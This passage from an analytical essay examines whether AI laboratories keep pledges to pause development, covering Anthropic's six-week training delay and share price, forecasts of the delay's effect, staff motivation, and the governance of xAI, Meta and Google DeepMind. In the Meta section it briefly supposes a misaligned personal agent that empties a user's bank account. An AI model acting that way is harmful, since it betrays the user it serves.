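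The trust is a weaker check than its right to appoint directors suggests. It has no end date, but others can amend its powers. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule it, and that it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If he is right, a long pause would depend mainly on the founders and, if they disagreed with the trust, on how employees voted.

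Outside shareholders can still sell, which can lower the share price. A low share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of employees' stock. Anthropic's large commitments to buy computing power add to this pressure, because a company that has to keep raising money can't ignore investors for long. But selling takes effect too slowly to stop a six-week delay.

### Seven days of share prices

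Prediction 4 is that a pause lowers the pausing laboratory's profit or market value. Anthropic's announcement was one of the first chances to check this against a public share price. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan, and closed 15.9% higher, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026).

Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributes much of that day's rise to other news, a Reuters report that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption. The shares had also been recovering from a slump. Anthropic sold them at $83, and they fell into the $70s before reaching $107 on the day of the announcement. Other technology shares rose sharply too. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reports gains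 of 7.35% for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and 10.14% for the security firm Palo Alto Networks.

Economists usually deal with such distractions through an event study, which estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market and subtracts that movement from the change on the day of the news. Suppose Anthropic's shares normally move twice as much as the Nasdaq index. The Nasdaq rose 1.45% on 30 November, so the market accounts for 2.9 points of Anthropic's rise and leaves 13 unexplained. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq rose 2.31% on the previous trading day. The same calculation leaves more than 6 points of that day's 10.98% gain unexplained, although Amodei had announced nothing.

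The factor of two is a guess. Nobody could have estimated it properly, because researchers normally use months of earlier prices, and 30 November was only the seventh day of trading in Anthropic's shares.

Even a real loss from the delay could have been too small to notice in the share price. At a discount rate of 12% a year, receiving every future profit six weeks late would reduce the company's value by about 1.4%, far less than the 11% and 16% that the share price had just moved on consecutive trading days.

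A share price also responds only to what investors didn't already expect. Some may have feared a longer pause, so they welcomed a short one. Others may have thought that better security mattered more than losing six weeks, or that a company willing to hold back a model must have a very good one. The essay covered the staff transfers and the pause in releases as well as the training delay, and one price change can't show what investors thought of each.

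The rise in Anthropic's share price is therefore only weak evidence against Prediction 4. It does count against a stronger claim that executives sometimes make, that investors would immediately punish any company that slowed down, because Anthropic announced several kinds of restraint within two weeks of going public and its shares still rose. A better test would compare many announcements by several companies, on days with less other news, and track revenue as well as share prices.

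### Six weeks or three days

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used to model the race, estimated how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research, so the run may start six weeks late but use better training methods.

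Lifland was more positive about the 14-day wait. He estimated that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The waits add up because each new model must go through one, but research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

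These delays are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei thought would make a big difference. He has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which would help more, but Gould and Bostock calculate that even 60 days would delay superintelligence by only about four months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. All these forecasts depend on a model of how quickly AI can improve itself, and nobody has been able to test that model in full.

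Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view can be reconciled with Lifland's, because Amodei was thinking about Anthropic's position in the race and Lifland about when danger would arrive. A rival could sell the better model for an extra six weeks even if dangerous capabilities arrived only three days later. If so, the delay is more useful as evidence of what Anthropic was willing to give up than as protection against catastrophe.

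The delay may still have cost Anthropic little. In a discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover for racing, somebody inside would probably expose it. Motivated staff can also enforce a promise this way, but only if they can see how the company is using its chips and are willing to risk their jobs.

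The delay is therefore weak evidence about Prediction 1, that a laboratory with a small lead is more likely to break a pause pledge. A company that was three months ahead and stopped completely for six weeks would lose nearly half its lead. If the delay sets Anthropic back only three days, it would lose about 3% of a lead that size. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that within hours the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model. If both companies wait for about the same time, neither loses ground to the other.

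Anthropic may also have had more of a lead than Amodei's description suggests. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the September call to slow down came from the company that was then winning. Prediction 1 implies that a leader will be more cautious, and a leader also has a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down while it is ahead.

Anthropic had accepted longer delays before. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei said the company had held back its Mythos model for four months. That delay probably cost more than the one in November, but the model was already finished, and Anthropic could still study and use it while customers waited.

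### More employees, fewer believers

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the pledge Anthropic had dropped in February, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included people who want AI to develop faster, so the total doesn't show how many wanted Anthropic to slow down.

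Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on its first day of trading. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety, spoke to the protesters. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with Anthropic in recent months. In Besley and Ghatak's model, such critics matter because they influence the people Anthropic wants to hire. If careful researchers stop believing in the mission, the company has to pay them more or do without them.

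Growth can weaken a mission even if nobody leaves. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by the summer of 2026, many of whom joined when it was already famous and paid very well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a laboratory's first 500 employees are motivated agents, but only 30% of its staff are when it has 5,000. If the laboratory loses 0.20 for each motivated agent it disillusions by betraying its mission, its average loss per employee is 0.16 with 500 employees and 0.06 with 5,000.

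If keeping a pledge costs 0.10 per employee, the small company keeps it and the large company breaks it. The large company has 1,500 believers, compared with 400 at the small one, and none of them has changed their mind. They have less influence because the business that a pause would interrupt has grown faster than the number of believers.

About one in ten of Anthropic's staff signed the July statement on pacing AI. That share doesn't establish how far this has gone, because people who care deeply about safety may have declined to sign a request they thought too weak.

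Wealth could make employees either less or more willing to protest. Someone who owns a lot of Anthropic stock stands to lose more if a pause reduces its value, and may be reluctant to complain while waiting to sell. After selling, the same person can afford to resign on principle. In Besley and Ghatak's terms, a bonus means less to a worker who is already rich, so the firm has to rely more on its mission to motivate them. A forecaster could learn from which employees leave once they are free to sell, and what reasons they give.

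Worries inside the company also give its leaders a selfish reason to slow down. Some staff already doubted that Anthropic could safely release its best internal models. A six-week delay and 100 transfers could be a small sacrifice if they persuaded these people to stay. We can't use the model to determine whether Amodei was trying to retain them or acting on the same beliefs, since both motives lead to the same decision.

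### When the mission requires a lead

Motivated agents can also oppose a pause. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's strategy of raising standards by example works better when it is the leading company, though he acknowledged that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic was racing to superintelligence so that it could also race to raise standards, which encourages others to do both. He also reported that Anthropic, in its share filing, makes self-improving AI central to its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without this technology.

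Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, put numbers on the case for carrying on. Suppose things go well with a probability of 80% if Anthropic builds the decisive system and 60% if somebody else does. If Anthropic stops alone, the chance is 60%. If it continues and has a 40% chance of winning, the overall chance is:

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60% = 68%

Continuing looks better by 8 percentage points, and it would look better with any chance of winning above zero. But this assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the race more dangerous. If competition from Anthropic makes every company hurry, and so lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than 8 points whoever wins, the world would be safer if Anthropic stopped. Much of the argument between Anthropic and its critics is about the size of that effect, and about whether Anthropic is 20 points safer than its rivals, which its employees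 have an obvious reason to believe.

An employee who accepts the 80% and 60% figures would see a long pause as a betrayal of the mission. The loss of 0.20 per worker then counts against pausing. To predict whether a laboratory's motivated staff would support a pause, a forecaster therefore also needs to know what they think would happen if a rival won.

Prediction 6, that a laboratory's internal characteristics do not matter, gets some of its best support from the similar delays that Anthropic and OpenAI both announced on 30 November. The companies have different founders, owners and controls, and Anthropic has relied more on its mission to recruit staff. One would expect similar delays from two profit-maximisers facing the same danger and the same politicians. But staff at both companies were pressing for caution, so their motivation could also have produced this result.

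A short delay that few people oppose can't distinguish between these explanations, because it requires little sacrifice from anyone. Amodei said Anthropic might extend the delay if its safety and security were not good enough by January. If OpenAI has resumed by then, Anthropic would lose ground in a close race by extending, and its founders have enough votes to do so even if every outside shareholder objects.

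## xAI and Meta: laboratories under one person's control

If the single-player model fits any laboratory, it should fit xAI and Meta, because a single person can make the decisions at each. Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, which absorbed it in February 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, share one controlling vote and have to agree among themselves before they can use it to prolong a delay.

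Much of xAI's and Meta's record looks like that of a rational follower, which gains when the leaders stop and loses when it stops alone. Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. xAI had no model near that level, so the pause would have barely restricted it and would have given it time to catch up. Meta was also behind for most of the period. On this account, Musk and Zuckerberg accept restraint only when it does little to hold back their own laboratories.

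### Votes, directors and staff

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the sale would leave Musk with about 82% of the votes. He holds most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class B holders alone elect 51% of the board. Only they can remove him as chief executive or chairman. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told the Reuters reporters Wang and Binnie that this was "not common", because a board can usually dismiss the chief executive. Other shareholders need 3% of the stock, worth about $53 billion at the offer price, to put most proposals to a vote.

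Zuckerberg owns nearly all of Meta's Class B stock, which gives him 61% of the votes with about 13% of the shares, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 11 of its 12 board nominees as independent, but Zuckerberg alone can decide whether they keep their seats. The board opposed a proposal to end the dual-class share structure, arguing that it lets managers focus on the long term.

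Zuckerberg has also replaced the people who build his models. After Llama 4, released in April 2025, got a lukewarm reception, he put Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of a new laboratory. *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint podcast, 2026) calls the result a "complete talent reboot". *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, repeatedly warned Wang late in 2025 that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta went ahead, and it expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double the previous year's. In Putnam's terms, Li could object but could not refuse ratification.

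Founder control prevents directors and investors from blocking Musk's or Zuckerberg's decisions, but it does little to keep researchers who can find another job. Half of xAI's 12 founding members had left by February 2026, and Zuckerberg needed Alexandr Wang partly to persuade people to leave other laboratories.

### Musk's promises

In May 2024, xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish a policy for handling severe risks. Sixteen companies agreed to the commitments at the summit and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). xAI released a draft policy in February 2025 and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version, which it missed (Çelebi, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, 2025). In July, it released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, although it had promised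 in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments (Fortune, 2025).

The final framework from xAI (2025), dated 20 August, describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which leaves it plenty of discretion. Even so, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI soon violated the framework by releasing Grok Code Fast 1.

Prediction 3, about cheap pledges, gets the direction right here but explains it poorly. Finishing a policy document costs very little for a company that spends billions on chips, so xAI saved almost nothing by being three months late. Neglect explains the delay better than calculation. If Musk didn't care about the deadline, nobody inside the company could make it matter to him.

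In September 2025 California's governor signed a law requiring the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies. xAI (2025) issued a new framework on 31 December, the day before the law took effect, and xAI (2026) issued another on 30 June. The dates suggest that enforcement got the company to publish on time, but they don't show whether it became more careful.

Musk's voting power has changed less than his statements on slowing down. In July 2023 he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but this was unrealistic, so xAI would try to build it well. In August 2026 he argued that his company needed to build powerful AI before others did, but Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could not follow his reason. On 12 September, an hour after Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier, Musk wrote that "Dario is right".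 Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, notes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

All of these statements are consistent with the preferences of a player in a stag hunt, who would race while others race and favour slowing once they seem willing. But Musk attached no commitment to his endorsement, and a laboratory that was behind would also want the leaders to slow down.

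Musk could also lose less from pausing xAI alone than from a joint pause, which is the reverse of what race models assume. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. That is $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025. If xAI paused alone, SpaceX could rent out the chips this freed, but if every laboratory paused, Anthropic might need fewer chips.

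### Meta's delay without a pledge

In its framework, published in February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk the company could not reduce, and would not release one that posed a "high" risk. The same month, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that Meta and xAI were among the companies that had not fulfilled every part of the Seoul promise. No Meta model is publicly known to have reached the critical level, so we don't know what the company would do if one did.

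Meta has already abandoned a different kind of promise. In July 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that he was committed to open-source AI, meaning models that anyone could download and modify. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Forlini (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that by October 2026 Meta was planning to sell subscriptions to its Muse assistant for $20 or $100 a month. It's hard to charge for a model that competitors can run for free. Openness had begun to cost Meta money, so the change fits Prediction 3, although more capable models also gave Meta a better safety reason for keeping them closed.

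Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown in September 2026. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reports his argument that competition already rewards safety, because laboratories are liable for harm and people won't use agents that are misaligned with them. He said Meta had held Muse back for several months to work on safety and security: "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

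His argument works best for harms that customers notice. A user whose agent empties their bank account will switch to another company or sue. But in a catastrophe, most of the victims may not be customers, and there may be no solvent company left to sue. Gan's model represents this difference between a laboratory's own losses and everyone else's.

The Muse delay is still a problem for judging laboratories by their pledges, because Meta waited for months without having promised to, while xAI missed commitments it had made. But a profit-maximiser might also delay a personal agent that handles people's email and money, because an early scandal could ruin the product. The delay therefore shows that Zuckerberg will wait when it protects Meta, but not whether he would do so to protect anyone else.

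On 9 November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that Meta did not sign, although the text commits signatories to outside testing only "where appropriate" and Zuckerberg had praised outside testing in September. Google didn't sign either, so Meta's absence is weak evidence about founder control. Six weeks earlier, Meta and Google had both signed the White House accord, which had no penalties.

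### Kings who could not borrow

A person with complete control can make and break promises quickly. Douglass North and Barry Weingast described this problem in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), a study of English public finance. The Stuart kings of the seventeenth century forced people to lend to them, repaid them late or not at all, and dismissed judges who obstructed them. Lenders knew that no one could make the king keep his word, so he found it hard to borrow.

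After the revolution of 1688, the Crown could no longer change the terms of its loans without Parliament, and judges became harder to dismiss. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% by 1739. North and Weingast argue that the Crown could borrow more because it had less freedom to default.

Historians dispute how much of this the constitution explains. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that British borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for decades after 1688 and moved with wars. David Stasavage argued that Parliament protected lenders only when a party that included many of them was in power. Likewise, an AI company's board that can block the end of a pause is useful only if its members want the pause to continue.

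Musk and Zuckerberg also have less need than a Stuart king to accept limits. SpaceX's prospectus warned buyers that they would have little or no influence, yet the company still expected to raise up to $85.7 billion. Investors wanted a share of the profits and trusted Musk to pursue them. A pause pledge would have to convince rivals and governments, who aren't lending him money.

A person with sole control of a laboratory can abandon a plan even without new information. Jackson and Yariv's theorem about groups that break their own pledges makes an exception for a dictator, but a dictator may care too much about the present. Suppose a founder gives every future gain or loss half the weight of a present one. A pause that brings a loss of 10 next year and a gain of 15 the year after is worth −5 + 7.5, or +2.5, today. Next year the loss is immediate, and the same pause is worth −10 + 7.5, or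 −2.5. The founder therefore promises sincerely to pause but, with nobody to object, doesn't do it.

### Vetoes protect whatever is already there

The political scientist George Tsebelis generalised the point in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change a policy. Adding one can make the policy harder to change or make no difference, but it can't make change easier. A veto player who always agrees with an existing one adds no constraint, so a board full of a founder's allies doesn't count as a second check.

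Suppose each veto player has a 50% chance of accepting a pause pledge, and a 60% chance of wanting to drop it once it hurts. All of them must agree to adopt the pledge, and all must agree to drop it. If they decide independently, the results are:

| Veto players | Pledge adopted | Kept, if adopted | Adopted and kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% | 16% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 78% | 10% |

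A pause pledge from a company with three veto players deserves almost twice as much trust as one from a company controlled by one person, but the company controlled by one person is more likely to make a pledge. If a laboratory is already racing, veto players make it harder to stop.

The protection is weaker if the same event changes everyone's mind. If the three always want to drop the pledge at the same time, it survives only 40% of the time, the same as when one person decides.

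In this example, a lasting pledge is most likely, at 39%, when one person can adopt it but three must agree to drop it. Musk or Zuckerberg could announce a pause tomorrow and give outsiders a veto over ending it, but a founder with most of the votes could probably revoke a veto that existed only in company rules. A contract or a law would be harder to undo, as California's law is for xAI.

### Behaving as if they maximised

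Defenders of simple models can accept all this and reply that it doesn't matter. Milton Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions describe what people think. A good billiards player makes shots as if he had worked out the geometry. Firms may behave as if they maximised profit, because those that don't will lose money and disappear. Armen Alchian had similarly argued in 1950 that the market selects profitable firms even if their managers are only guessing.

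This kind of selection works only when firms fail often and quickly. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and another $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and investors then bought its shares. Meta made an operating profit of $83 billion in 2025 while spending about $21 billion on Reality Labs, the division behind its virtual-reality projects. Zuckerberg had already spent tens of billions of dollars on a virtual world that few people wanted. A founder who spent that way in an industry of small firms with thin margins would have gone bankrupt, but Meta's profits let him fund another expensive project.

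Friedman's argument partly holds here. Llama 4's poor reception led Zuckerberg to rebuild his team, so competition can influence even a founder whom nobody can dismiss. A laboratory that stopped for two years would probably drop out of the leading group, so the companies we observe at the frontier are the ones that kept going. But Friedman's argument is about how firms behave on average, and with so few laboratories a forecaster needs to know what each will do. Forlini describes a slowdown as only as effective as its weakest link. That is slightly too strong, because the other laboratories could still slow down by as much as their lead over Meta allowed, though one founder's opinion could set that limit.

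Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond offered a different defence of simple models in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992). They thought Allison had presented too weak a version of the rational-actor model, giving little attention to how each side anticipates the other. His model of organisational routines assumed that simple rules produce crude behaviour, but many simple rules together can produce quite sophisticated behaviour. They also found that his bureaucratic politics model had so many variables that its predictions were unclear. And it treated a president as one bargainer among several, though a president appoints the others and can overrule them.

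Their complaint about hierarchy fits Meta very well. Zuckerberg could settle the matter Li warned Alexandr Wang about, so the warnings weren't bargaining between equals. Their complaint about loose theories applies to most alternatives to the single-player model, but less to counting veto players, because a forecaster can read a company's charter before anything happens.

### A laboratory that asked to be separate

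The person who runs Google DeepMind does not control it. Google bought DeepMind, then a small London company, in 2014, and DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence. In May 2021, Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that Google had ended the talks, in which the founders had sought a legal structure like a non-profit's, partly because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team.

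A single-player model of Google easily explains the refusal, since Google had paid for years of DeepMind's losses and would not give away control of the result. But the negotiations show that DeepMind's leaders and Google wanted different things, which the model leaves out.

Independence would have given DeepMind's leaders something like a veto, though a weak one if they still depended on Google for computing power. Without it, the policy Demis Hassabis supported when he endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September would need his parent company's approval. If he promised to pause and Google refused, he would break the promise against his will, which is called involuntary defection. Musk endorsed the same essay on the same day, but if he promised to pause xAI and then didn't, the most likely reason would be that he had changed his mind.

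### Which person decides

On the question of staff, Meta gives some support to Prediction 6, that what happens inside a laboratory does not matter. Meta's chief scientist and dozens of colleagues signed the July statement on pacing AI, but Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown seven weeks later.

The prediction accounts poorly for who runs the laboratory. In September 2026, Musk and Zuckerberg both controlled laboratories that were trying to catch up, but they gave opposite answers to the same proposal. Zuckerberg's answer stayed the same after Meta released Muse Wonder in October, when he told the *Financial Times* that the company had reached the frontier. If his place in the race had determined his view, his view might have changed when his place did.

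The two companies' payoffs differ too, since SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and Meta sells an assistant to consumers. The evidence also consists mostly of statements, and Musk gave up nothing by making his. But SpaceX told investors that it was "highly dependent" on Musk and that losing him could disrupt its strategy. Lawyers write such warnings broadly, yet this one would seem unnecessary if another chief executive facing the same market would make the same choices. A cleaner test would be a change in who controls a laboratory while its rivals, lead and finances stayed the same, and neither xAI nor Meta has had one.
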